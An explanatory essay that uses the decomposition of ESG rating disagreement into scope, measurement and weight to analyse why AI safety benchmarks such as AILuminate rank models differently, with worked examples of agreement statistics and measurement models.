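# Why raters disagree on value-laden constructs and what that means for AI safety benchmarks

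## Ratings, constructs and safety benchmarks

Credit rating agencies assess one fairly well-defined quantity, the probability that a borrower will default, and they agree almost perfectly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.99 between their ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance agree much less. For 924 firms that six prominent ESG agencies all rated in 2014, the correlation between two agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across pairs. A firm in the top tenth of one agency's ratings could score below average in another's.

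The 0.99 is only illustrative, since credit ratings are letters and Berg and colleagues had to convert them to whole numbers to calculate a correlation. But the gap is far too wide for that to matter. They offer two explanations. Creditworthiness has a settled meaning, whereas ESG performance rests on values that differ between people and change over time. Financial reporting has also had a century to converge, while much ESG disclosure is voluntary and follows competing standards. The second explanation concerns data quality and has little to do with values, so the gap should not be read entirely as moral disagreement.

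Benchmarks that score AI models for harmlessness, honesty or alignment also disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. Whether the explanations for ESG disagreement apply here depends on what each benchmark measures and how.

### Constructs and value judgments

A construct is the quality that the makers of a score want to measure, and an indicator is one observable item they use to measure it. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of melancholia, which nobody observes directly, so clinicians ask about depressed mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep. A category is a group of indicators about the same attribute. Berg and colleagues, for instance, grouped eleven indicators from their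 six agencies into a category called Water, including one agency's figure for water recycling and another's for managing water stress.

A construct is value-laden if its definition depends partly on judgments about what is good or important. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova counts well-being, health and freedom as value-laden, and argues that science should keep making claims about them, under principles that still need working out. Safety is value-laden too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, yet one may judge it worse on safety, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of innocent requests that can have harmful consequences, acknowledges in its limitations section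 that its scoring rules encode the norms of its reviewers, who were mostly researchers and engineers in a United States workplace.

Value-laden constructs can still be measured. Values enter mainly when somebody sets the definition, and applying it afterwards can be quite mechanical. For example, under the defamation rule in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, an answer may contain damaging falsehoods about a person who has been dead for at least 25 years, but not about a living person. Choosing 25 years is a value judgment, but applying the cutoff only requires checking a date of death.

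Hanna Wallach and colleagues distinguish four stages of measurement at which such choices arise, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their scheme to AI benchmarks. The first stage is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that different people attach to a word like "harmless". The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition derived from the background concept for one purpose. The third is the measuring instrument, and the fourth is the measurements it produces. Two benchmarks can use the same word but differ at any later stage.

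### The parts of a safety benchmark

Desai and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. This definition leaves out several steps. AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in detail, is a good example.

Its official dataset has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and hate. Contractors wrote them with two kinds of user in mind: one who asks for harmful help outright, and one who knows a little about AI safety and adds a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. The model being tested answers each prompt, with no follow-up.

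A judge then decides whether each answer violates the written standard. Having people judge thousands of answers per model would be expensive and hard to repeat, so MLCommons relies on automated judges, which are language models or trained classifiers. AILuminate combines several of them. Each judge has an adjustable cutoff for labeling an answer "violating". Lowering the cutoff reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. The designers chose to keep misses rare and accepted a high rate of false alarms.

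The sub-score for a hazard is the percentage of answers to that hazard's prompts that violate the standard. The total score is the same percentage over all the prompts. AILuminate then uses a second set of cutoffs to turn these percentages into grades. It divides the model's percentage by that of a reference system, drawn from the best-scoring small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1% violating answers, regardless of the reference system. A model that violates the standard in 1.2% of its answers is therefore "Good" if the reference system's percentage is 1.0%, but "Fair" if it is 0.7%. Most safety benchmarks don't use a reference system, but they also count yes-or-no judgments. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on the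 proportion of answers that pass or fail.

Each part has a rough counterpart in an ESG rating. The pairing below is an analogy, since Berg and colleagues studied companies, not AI models.

| Safety benchmark | ESG rating | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of harm categories | Choice of attributes, such as water or lobbying | Scope |
| Prompts within a category | Indicators within a category | Measurement |
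| The model's answers | The firm's records and disclosures | Measurement |
| Judge | The agency's analysts and procedures | Measurement |
| Cutoff for a violation | Rule that turns a raw figure into a score | Measurement |
| Sub-score for one harm | Category score | Measurement, accumulated from the steps above |
| Total | Overall rating | Weight, in how the sub-scores combine |

Raters can disagree because they cover different categories (scope divergence), assess the same category differently (measurement divergence), or give the same categories different importance in the total (weight divergence). Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement among ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight.

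Prompts within one harm category are indicators of the same attribute, so benchmarks that use different prompts for that category differ in measurement rather than scope. Berg and colleagues treat company ratings the same way. If one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits, both cover labour practices but measure them differently. Likewise, two benchmarks differ in measurement if one tests cybercrime with blunt requests and the other with requests wrapped in a pretext. By contrast, the first version of AILuminate has no category for social bias, so a benchmark that includes social bias differs from it in scope.

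The analogy is weakest for the model's answers. A factory discharges waste into a river whether or not an agency looks for it, but a model's answer to a test prompt exists only because somebody sent the prompt. Most models also generate text with some randomness, so a second run may produce a different answer. Benchmark makers therefore produce part of the evidence they score, which is another way measurement divergence can arise.

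### Raters and the statistics of agreement

A rater is whatever assigns a score. In company ratings, the rater is the agency. In AI safety, it can be a human annotator, an automated judge or a whole benchmark. Annotators and automated judges rate single answers, while a benchmark rates a model. These raters also depend on one another. To train AILuminate's automated judges, MLCommons had three people label each sampled answer and took the majority vote, and the benchmark's grade is based on those judges. An answer that split the annotators two to one got the same training label as one on which all three agreed, so disagreement among annotators can be lost before anyone compares benchmarks.

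Agreement among raters is evidence that they apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but it does not show that the scheme captures the construct (validity). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that oversimplified guidelines can by themselves produce high agreement. This might happen with AILuminate's rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, under which annotators check whether an answer gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but are told to ignore whether the advice is true. Two careful annotators should nearly always agree, and both would pass a wrong dosage with a disclaimer attached. The rule may be sensible for a benchmark that cannot employ doctors, but the annotators' agreement would be little evidence of whether the advice is safe. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 53.4% of the language model benchmarks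 it reviewed came with a justification of their validity as measures of something important.

The statistics used to express agreement measure different things. The ESG figures above are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Comparisons of benchmarks more often use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. If one benchmark reports violations in 1%, 2% and 3% of three models' answers and another reports 10%, 20% and 30%, both correlations equal exactly 1, although the second benchmark reports ten times as many violations. Agreement of this kind is enough for choosing the safest of the three models, but it doesn't help in deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

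For labels such as "violating" and "safe", the simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. This flatters them when one label is rare, because two raters who nearly always say "safe" will mostly coincide whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used each label at their own overall rate but assigned labels independently of the other rater.

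Suppose two automated judges each review the same 100 answers. Each flags 10, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flags, so observed agreement is $p_o = 0.90$. By chance they would both flag $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of the answers and both pass $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so chance agreement is $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. If each judge instead flags 50 answers, 45 of them in common, they still disagree on 10 answers and $p_o$ is still 0.90, but $p_e$ falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa's sensitivity to how often judges flag answers matters in safety testing because well-trained models seldom break the rules. James recommends interpreting kappa alongside the balance of labels, and notes that an alternative, Gwet's AC1, tends to be more stable when one label dominates.

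Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, so a two-to-one split among three annotators counts as one third. It averages these shares over all items and then corrects for chance using the pooled frequency of each label. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can count a near miss on a numerical scale as less serious than a wide one. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes a use for it that crosses two kinds of rater: add a language model's labels to those of a group of human annotators, recompute alpha, and see whether the model agrees with the people about as well as they agree with one another.

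Alpha for the six ESG agencies is 0.55. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, preferred values above 0.8 and regarded 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Such thresholds are conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable for Cohen's kappa, and James reports that no set of cutoffs is universally accepted.

### Constructs that cause their indicators and constructs made of them

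Whether a low correlation indicates a problem with the measures depends on how the construct relates to its indicators.

In one kind of case the construct causes the indicators. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, cite intelligence: a person's score on each subtest responds to how intelligent the person is. In symbols,

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the construct, $y_i$ an indicator, $\lambda_i$ the strength of the link and $\varepsilon_i$ an error peculiar to that indicator. If all the variables have the same standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is simply $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Two strong indicators with links of 0.8 correlate at 0.64. Weaken one link to 0.2 and the correlation drops to 0.16. So under this model a low correlation shows that at least one indicator is poor.

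In the other kind of case the indicators make up the construct. Avila and colleagues use socio-economic status, which one can define as a combination of occupation, education, income and place of residence. A rise in income raises a person's status without giving them another year of school. These indicators may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and dropping one because it fits poorly with the rest changes what the score is about. Bollen and Bauldry divide this second group further. Causal indicators, such as divorce or a change of job for exposure to stress, influence a construct that also has other, unlisted causes. Composite indicators simply add up, with chosen weights, to a total:

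$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The total score on a safety benchmark is a composite in this sense, because the benchmark's makers compute it by formula, but that does not settle what harmlessness itself is. Training might give a model a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, which then affects its answers about weapons, fraud and harassment alike. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) considers a hypothesis of this sort for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and derives a testable prediction that if a single construct drives the responses, a single dimension should account for the pattern in which models pass and fail. One can equally define harmlessness as a good record across a list of unrelated hazards. A model could then guard private data well and handle questions about self-harm badly without any error in measurement.

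Desai and colleagues make the same allowance for their own weak correlations, which they say may reflect the nature of safety concepts and not poor measurement. They compare them to the Apgar score, a quick check on newborn babies that adds up five separate observations that need not correlate. Researchers have to use a construct's definition to decide which kind it is, because correlations cannot settle the question. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that indicators may correlate strongly because they share a method or similar wording, and that a coherent composite may have parts that do not correlate at all.

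Treating harmlessness as a composite can explain why a model's privacy and violent-crime sub-scores do not move together, or why two benchmarks that cover different harms rank models differently, but not why two benchmarks disagree about privacy when both define it the same way. Similarly, the parts of the Apgar score need not move together, but two midwives who examine the same baby at the same minute should still reach about the same total.

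## How ESG rating disagreement was split into scope, measurement and weight

Two agencies may rate the same company differently because they define good performance differently, or because they share a definition but gather different evidence for it. Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, separated these possibilities, using "theorization" for an agency's choice of what to measure and "commensurability" for whether agencies measure the same thing consistently. They found that ESG agencies differed in theorization and also had low commensurability.

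Chatterji and colleagues couldn't tell how much each contributed, because they had only a small part of the indicators behind the ratings. Suppose two agencies disagree about a mining company, and a researcher can see only their scores for water and executive pay. If those scores match, the disagreement must come from the indicators the researcher can't see. The agencies might cover different subjects there, or measure the same subjects differently.

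If ESG rating agencies differ mainly in what they choose to measure, investors could read the agencies' definitions and pick the rating closest to their own priorities. Reading the definitions would help much less if the agencies differ mainly in how they measure the same things. Research on the causes of ESG disagreement has accumulated slowly, and *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) still calls it "surprisingly scarce".

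Berg and colleagues first circulated their analysis of the complete set of indicators from six agencies, 709 in all, in 2019. They divided theorization into scope and weight. They kept the two separate, rather than treating an omitted subject as one with a weight of zero, because agencies don't collect data on subjects outside their scope. An investor who thinks an agency undervalues lobbying can increase its weight only if the agency has a lobbying score.

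"Aggregate Confusion" also rules out ratings shopping as an explanation for the disagreement. Researchers have offered it as a reason why credit ratings differ, since companies pay for their own credit ratings and can shop around for a favourable one. ESG ratings are paid for by the investors who use them, not by the companies being rated.

### Firms and categories

The six agencies were KLD (Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini), Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. In 2014 they covered between 1,665 firms (S&P Global) and 9,662 (MSCI), and all six rated 924 firms. Berg and colleagues chose 2014 because it gave the largest shared sample that still included KLD, the source academics had used most. Every agency gave these 924 firms a higher average score than it gave all the firms it covered, so the sample is not typical.

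KLD publishes no overall rating, only a list of strengths and weaknesses for each firm. Berg and colleagues therefore followed most academic users of KLD and subtracted the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths. They then rescaled all six ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the 924 firms. An agency that is harsher than the others on every firm by the same amount then no longer counts as disagreeing with them, so the method explains only disagreement about how firms compare with each other.

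The agencies disagreed considerably, as their low Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 indicates. In a December 2020 working version of their paper, Berg and colleagues counted only 15 firms that all six agencies placed in the best fifth of the sample, which contains about 184 firms. Six unrelated ratings would on average have produced fewer than one such firm, so the agencies agreed far more than chance would predict. But an investor who wanted companies that all six considered leaders would have had very few to choose from.

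To find the source of the disagreement, Berg and colleagues first needed a way to compare the agencies' indicators. Moody's had 38 indicators and Refinitiv had 282. Refinitiv grouped its indicators under four main headings, KLD used seven, and the others used three: environmental, social and governance. Hardly any indicators were identical. If the researchers had compared only identical ones, they would have found no overlap, and all of the disagreement would have counted as scope divergence.

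"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" grouped indicators by the attribute each was meant to capture, regardless of the data or method behind it, and put each indicator in exactly one category. It added a category whenever at least two indicators from different agencies described an attribute that no existing category covered. For example, forests were initially part of biodiversity but became a separate category because two agencies each had an indicator for them.

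The result was 64 categories. All six agencies covered ten of them, including water, energy, health and safety, product safety and executive pay. Only three covered taxes. Another 94 indicators had no counterpart at any other agency, so each became a separate category. Refinitiv had 42 of them, nearly all financial measures such as growth in net income, which the other agencies did not treat as part of ESG.

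### Category scores and checkable facts

An agency's score for a firm in one category is the average of its indicators there:

$$C_{fkj} = \frac{1}{n_{fkj}} \sum_{i \in N_{fkj}} I_{fki}$$

Here $f$ is the firm, $k$ the agency and $j$ the category. $N_{fkj}$ is the set of indicators the agency has for that firm in that category, $n_{fkj}$ is their number, and $I_{fki}$ is the value of indicator $i$. For example, Refinitiv's water score averages its indicators for discharges into water, water recycling and water use.

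Measurement divergence, the difference between agencies' scores in the same category, was large. In the working version, Berg and colleagues report average correlations between agencies of 0.55 for environmental policy, 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. KLD's and Sustainalytics' scores for responsible marketing had a correlation of −0.5, so firms that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

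Agencies disagreed about plain facts as well as matters that take some discretion, such as whether marketing is responsible. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both recorded whether a firm had joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on matters such as human rights and corruption, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Their scores for whether the chair of the board and the chief executive were separate people had a correlation of only 0.59. If both agencies had answered only yes or no, and each had answered yes for half of the firms, a correlation of 0.59 would mean that they disagreed on about one firm in five.

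The agencies may disagree for mundane reasons, such as one using records that are a year older, or the two differing on how to treat a chair who recently stepped down as chief executive. Either way, the 0.59 can't come from a deep conflict of values, because both agencies thought the question worth asking and anyone can look up the answer. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that ratings of a value-laden construct can diverge for reasons that have little to do with values.

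Agencies agreed more on aggregate scores than on individual categories. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the overall environmental score. Some disagreements evidently cancel out when an agency combines its categories. The average correlations for the social and governance scores were 0.42 and 0.30.

### Recovering each agency's weights

Next, Berg and colleagues needed to know how each agency combined its categories. They did not know the formulas with certainty, so they estimated them from the ratings. For each agency they ran a regression across the 924 firms:

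$$R_{fk} = \sum_j w_{kj}\, C_{fkj} + \varepsilon_{fk}, \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0$$

$R_{fk}$ is the agency's actual rating of the firm, $w_{kj}$ is the weight it appears to give category $j$, and $\varepsilon_{fk}$ is the part of the rating the formula doesn't reproduce. The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. The weights can't be negative, because the researchers already knew which direction was good for every indicator, and no agency would lower a firm's rating for doing well. Where an agency had no data on a firm in a category, the researchers entered a zero, which in effect treats missing data as poor performance.

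$R^2$ measures the share of the variation in the actual ratings that such a formula reproduces. It was 0.99 for KLD, 0.98 for S&P Global, 0.96 for Moody's, 0.92 for Refinitiv, 0.90 for Sustainalytics and 0.79 for MSCI. The KLD figure is less impressive because the researchers had built KLD's total themselves by simple addition and subtraction. The formula fits MSCI worst because MSCI uses different weights for different industries. Within single industries, its $R^2$ was well above 0.90.

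These results justify treating an ESG rating as a weighted sum, which the rest of the method requires, but they do not guarantee that each weight is right. If scores for two categories usually rise and fall together, the regression can move weight from one to the other and fit almost as well.

The estimated weights differed a lot between agencies. KLD's three most heavily weighted categories were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

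A safety benchmark with a published formula would not need this step. With AILuminate, for instance, anyone can use the number of prompts to work out how much each hazard counts.

### Splitting the gap for one firm

Take two agencies, $a$ and $b$, and one firm. Some categories are common to both agencies, and others are exclusive to one of them. Write $\hat R_a$ and $\hat R_b$ for the ratings that the estimated formulas produce. The gap between them is the sum of three terms:

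$$\hat R_a - \hat R_b = \Delta_{\text{scope}} + \Delta_{\text{meas}} + \Delta_{\text{weight}}$$

The scope term uses only the exclusive categories. It is what they add to one agency's rating minus what they add to the other's:

$$\Delta_{\text{scope}} = C_{a,\text{ex}} \cdot w_{a,\text{ex}} - C_{b,\text{ex}} \cdot w_{b,\text{ex}}$$

Each $C$ is now a list of category scores, and each $w$ is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results.

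The measurement term uses only the common categories and applies a single set of weights, $w^*$, to both agencies. With equal weights, only the scores can make a difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{meas}} = (C_{a,\text{com}} - C_{b,\text{com}}) \cdot w^*$$

The weight term is the remainder. It measures how far each agency's rating moves when its own weights replace the shared ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{weight}} = C_{a,\text{com}} \cdot (w_{a,\text{com}} - w^*) - C_{b,\text{com}} \cdot (w_{b,\text{com}} - w^*)$$

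Here is a made-up firm that two raters score in two common categories and one exclusive category each.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the common categories | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Weights of the common categories | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Score in the exclusive category | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight of the exclusive category | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rating | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Rater A's rating is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.60$, and Rater B's is $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, a gap of 0.44. Let both shared weights be 0.4.

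- **Scope:** A's exclusive category adds 0.10 to its rating and B's takes 0.10 away, so scope contributes $0.10 - (-0.10) = 0.20$.
- **Measurement:** A's scores differ from B's by 0.8 in one common category and −0.4 in the other. Under the shared weights this gives $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.
- **Weight:** Going from the shared weights to its own raises A's rating by $1 \times 0.1 - 0 \times 0.1 = 0.10$ and B's by $-0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The difference is 0.08.

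The scope, measurement and weight terms add up to 0.44. The raters disagree in both categories they share but in opposite directions, so the difference in one cancels half of the 0.32 from the other. A firm's measurement term can therefore be small even when two agencies agree on few individual categories.

The split between measurement and weight also depends on the choice of $w^*$. If the shared weights were A's own, measurement would contribute 0.28 and weight −0.04. With B's weights, measurement would contribute 0.04 and weight 0.20. Scope stays at 0.20 and the other two add up to 0.24 whichever weights are used. To avoid favouring either agency, Berg and colleagues put both agencies' ratings and scores for the common categories into one regression for each pair and estimated the single set of weights that fits the two together best.

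Berg and colleagues use the mining company Barrick Gold as an example. On the common scale, Refinitiv rated it 0.52, above average, and KLD rated it −1.10, far below average. The gap between the fitted ratings is 1.60, of which 0.41 comes from scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. Refinitiv covered resource efficiency and the board of directors, which KLD did not, and both improved Barrick's rating. KLD gave the company much lower marks for business ethics and executive pay, but a higher mark for its treatment of indigenous rights. Executive pay accounts for about a third of the gap.

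An investor can use the decomposition to see where the agencies' ratings of Barrick differ, but not to determine which agency is right about executive pay. The decomposition compares the ratings only with each other, and there is no reliable measure of true ESG performance to compare them with.

### From single firms to shares

Berg and colleagues used the variance of the gap between two agencies' ratings, which is large when the agencies often disagree by a wide margin in either direction. The average gap over all 924 firms would always be 0, because each agency's ratings average 0 and the positive and negative gaps cancel exactly.

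The variance of a sum splits neatly. Write $\Delta$ for the whole gap. Its variance is its covariance with itself, and since $\Delta$ is the sum of three terms,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{scope}}, \Delta) + \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{meas}}, \Delta) + \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{weight}}, \Delta)$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high for the same firms and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Dividing each covariance by $\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)$ gives shares that add up to 100%. The share of weight divergence, for example, is

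$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{weight}}, \Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_{\text{weight}}) + \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{weight}}, \Delta_{\text{scope}}) + \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{weight}}, \Delta_{\text{meas}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}$$

A share is negative when the covariances on the right are negative enough to outweigh the variance. Suppose two agencies rate just two firms and measure everything identically. For one firm, scope contributes 1.0 to the gap and weight contributes −0.2, so the gap is 0.8. For the other firm the signs are reversed and the gap is −0.8. The variance of the gap is then 0.64. The covariance of scope with the gap is 0.8 and that of weight is −0.16, so scope has a share of 125% and weight a share of −25%. Weight's share is negative because the agencies' different weights bring their ratings closer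 together.

So a small share can hide a considerable difference. In the working version, Berg and colleagues also give the average size of each term, ignoring its sign. Measurement moved the two ratings of a typical firm apart or together by 0.54 standard deviations, scope by 0.48 and weight by 0.34. The average effect of weight is thus more than half that of measurement, though much of it offsets the other two.

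### The results

The overall shares of 56% for measurement, 38% for scope and 6% for weight are averages over the 15 possible pairs of the six agencies. The shares vary a great deal from pair to pair, as this selection from Berg and colleagues shows. The row without MSCI is a simple average of the ten pairs that exclude MSCI.

| Pair | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
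| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Average of the 10 pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |

KLD and MSCI are a useful check on the method. MSCI had owned KLD since 2010, and the two ratings probably drew on very similar data, so measurement should matter little between them if the decomposition works. It does matter little. Their category scores had an average correlation of 0.69, while KLD's average correlations with the other four agencies were between 0.12 and 0.21. KLD and MSCI differ mostly in scope, the list of subjects each one rates.

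Moody's and Refinitiv are nearly the reverse. Most of their disagreement comes from categories that both cover, even though Refinitiv had more than seven times as many indicators. A category adds to scope divergence only if it carries weight in the rating and firms differ in it, and many of Refinitiv's extra indicators had little influence on its ratings. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv also have most of their categories in common, which leaves them more categories to weight differently. Weight accounts for a larger share of their disagreement than it does for any other pair.

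MSCI considerably raises the average share of divergence attributed to scope. About half of its 68 indicators are "exposure scores", which record how relevant an issue is to a company rather than how well the company handles it. No other agency had similar indicators, so these scores are treated as categories exclusive to MSCI and counted as scope divergence. Berg and colleagues say the scores work much like weights that vary from company to company, so part of MSCI's scope divergence is arguably disagreement about importance. Without MSCI, measurement accounts for about two thirds of the divergence.

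Weight accounts for a small share of the disagreement even though KLD and Moody's have no top priorities in common. This is partly because of the offsetting described above, and partly because weights matter only to the extent that a firm's scores are uneven. In the made-up example, Rater A's scores in the common categories are 1 and 0, and replacing its weights of 0.5 and 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.4 lowers the rating by 0.10. If both scores had been 1, the same change would have made no difference. If agencies tend to give a firm similarly high or low scores in every category, they can disagree about priorities and still rank firms in much the same order.

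Given these shares, adopting the same weights would do little to reduce disagreement between most pairs of agencies. Two agencies could also rate only the categories they both cover, but they would lose information about the rest and still measure the shared categories differently. Measurement disagreements affected overall ratings most in climate risk management, product safety, corporate governance, corruption and environmental management systems. Agencies also disagreed sharply about environmental fines and staff turnover, but these categories carried too little weight to affect the overall ratings much.

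Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate, and perhaps desirable, because investors' priorities also differ. They consider measurement divergence a problem if ESG ratings should ultimately rest on verifiable facts. The chair and chief executive category supports their concern about measurement, as does the rater effect they found, in which one agency's scores for a firm tend to move together across categories.

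The 56% attributed to measurement includes some disagreement about values. The agency that judges labour practices by staff turnover and the one that counts lawsuits may both have their numbers right. They differ over what good labour practices consist of, which is partly a question of values. A large measurement share therefore shows that agencies score the same categories differently, but not how often one of them is mistaken.

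## What the ESG shares depend on

Berg and colleagues had to decide which indicators belong in the same category before they could attribute any disagreement to scope or measurement. For example, if one rater uses staff turnover and another uses labour lawsuits, the resulting gap between their ratings counts as a difference in measurement when both indicators are categorised as labour practices, but as a difference in scope when each has its own category.

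### How firm the split is

How much of the disagreement counts as scope depends on how broadly the indicators are grouped. All of it would if only identical indicators were matched, and none would if every indicator went into a single category. The 64 categories fall between these extremes and vary in breadth. Forests contains two indicators, while supply chain contains 41, because the researchers could find no narrower topic among them that the agencies shared. Agencies will differ more on such a broad category, and all of that difference counts as measurement.

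To test how much their own categories mattered, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators again, using 26 general issues from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which writes disclosure standards for companies. Measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. Broader categories should raise that share, and four percentage points is a small increase given that the SASB list is less than half as long as their own.

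Changing the method made more difference. In a regression-based decomposition, scope mattered as much as measurement, while weight still mattered little. Berg and colleagues also repeated the original decomposition with data from 2017, without KLD, and measurement again had the largest share. But the estimated formulas reproduced some ratings less well that year, with $R^2$ falling from 0.79 to 0.68 for MSCI and from 0.92 to 0.82 for Refinitiv.

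The small share for weight is therefore the most robust of the three results. It is small in every version, and only 10% even without MSCI. An extreme choice of categories would guarantee a small share, because agencies with no categories in common, or only one, have nothing to weight differently. But the categories that Berg and colleagues used left room for weights to matter. The split between scope and measurement is less robust. Measurement has a large share under any reasonable choice of categories, but whether that share is larger than scope's depends on the analyst's categories and method.

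### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern called the rater effect, in which an agency's scores for a firm move together across categories. Suppose Agency A gives a firm 1 for water and 1 for labour practices, and Agency B gives it −1 for both. Their scores differ by 2 in each category, and their averages also differ by 2. Without a rater effect, A might give 1 and −1, and B −1 and 1. Their scores would still differ by 2 in each category, but their averages would be equal.

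Berg and colleagues looked for this effect by explaining category scores with up to three components:

$$C_{fkj} = \alpha_f + \beta_{fk} + \gamma_{fj} + \varepsilon_{fkj}$$

Here $\alpha_f$ is firm $f$'s general standing with all agencies, $\beta_{fk}$ is how much better or worse agency $k$ rates the firm across all categories, and $\gamma_{fj}$ is how much better or worse all agencies rate the firm in category $j$. The last term is the remainder. They ran four regressions with different combinations of these components.

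| Components included | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Firm | 0.22 |
| Firm and firm–rater | 0.38 |
| Firm and firm–category | 0.47 |
| Firm, firm–category and firm–rater | 0.62 |

The identity of the firm alone explains 22% of the variation in scores. Adding the firm–rater component raises this by 16 percentage points, or by 15 if the firm–category component is already included. So which agency gives the score matters quite a lot, even after allowing for the firm's general standing and its record in each category.

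Part of the increase is automatic, because a regression with thousands of extra terms will fit some random noise. If the regressions covered only the ten categories that all six agencies share, with no missing scores, there were 55,440 scores, and the firm–rater component added 4,620 free terms. A rough calculation from the 38% that the full model leaves unexplained suggests that noise would contribute about 4 of the 15 percentage points, leaving a substantial effect of about 11 points.

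A second test measured how few of each agency's categories were enough to reproduce its overall rating. For S&P Global, 10% of the categories accounted for 75% of the variation in the rating. This is weaker evidence, since a firm that is well run might do well in every category. The four regressions account for that possibility by including the firm's standing with all agencies.

Berg and colleagues suggest several causes. Agencies may assign analysts to firms instead of topics, so that an analyst who admires a company's workplace practices also rates its product safety more favourably, a halo effect familiar from staff appraisals. Another possibility, which came up in their discussions with S&P Global, is that some agencies send firms a questionnaire and won't give a good score on any indicator the firm leaves blank, however well it performs. A firm that ignores most of the questionnaire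 would then score badly in many categories even if no analyst had formed an opinion of it. Agencies might also have commercial reasons to favour some firms, as researchers have suggested for credit ratings.

None of these causes is established, and they have different remedies. Reassigning analysts, for example, would not change a rule on how to score blank answers. A rater effect also need not be a mistake. An agency that looks mainly for written policies will give higher scores in every category to companies with good paperwork, even if it applies its method consistently.

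### Who a company is compared with

Most ESG agencies score companies relative to others in their industry, so a company's score depends partly on who the others are. Refinitiv turns a figure such as carbon emissions into a percentile:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of companies with a worse value} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{number with the same value})}{\text{number of companies with a value}}$$

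The company counts itself among those with the same value. If eight of the other nine companies in its group emit more than it does, it scores $(8 + 0.5)/10$, or 85%. In a cleaner group of ten, where only two others emit more, the same emissions give it a score of 25%.

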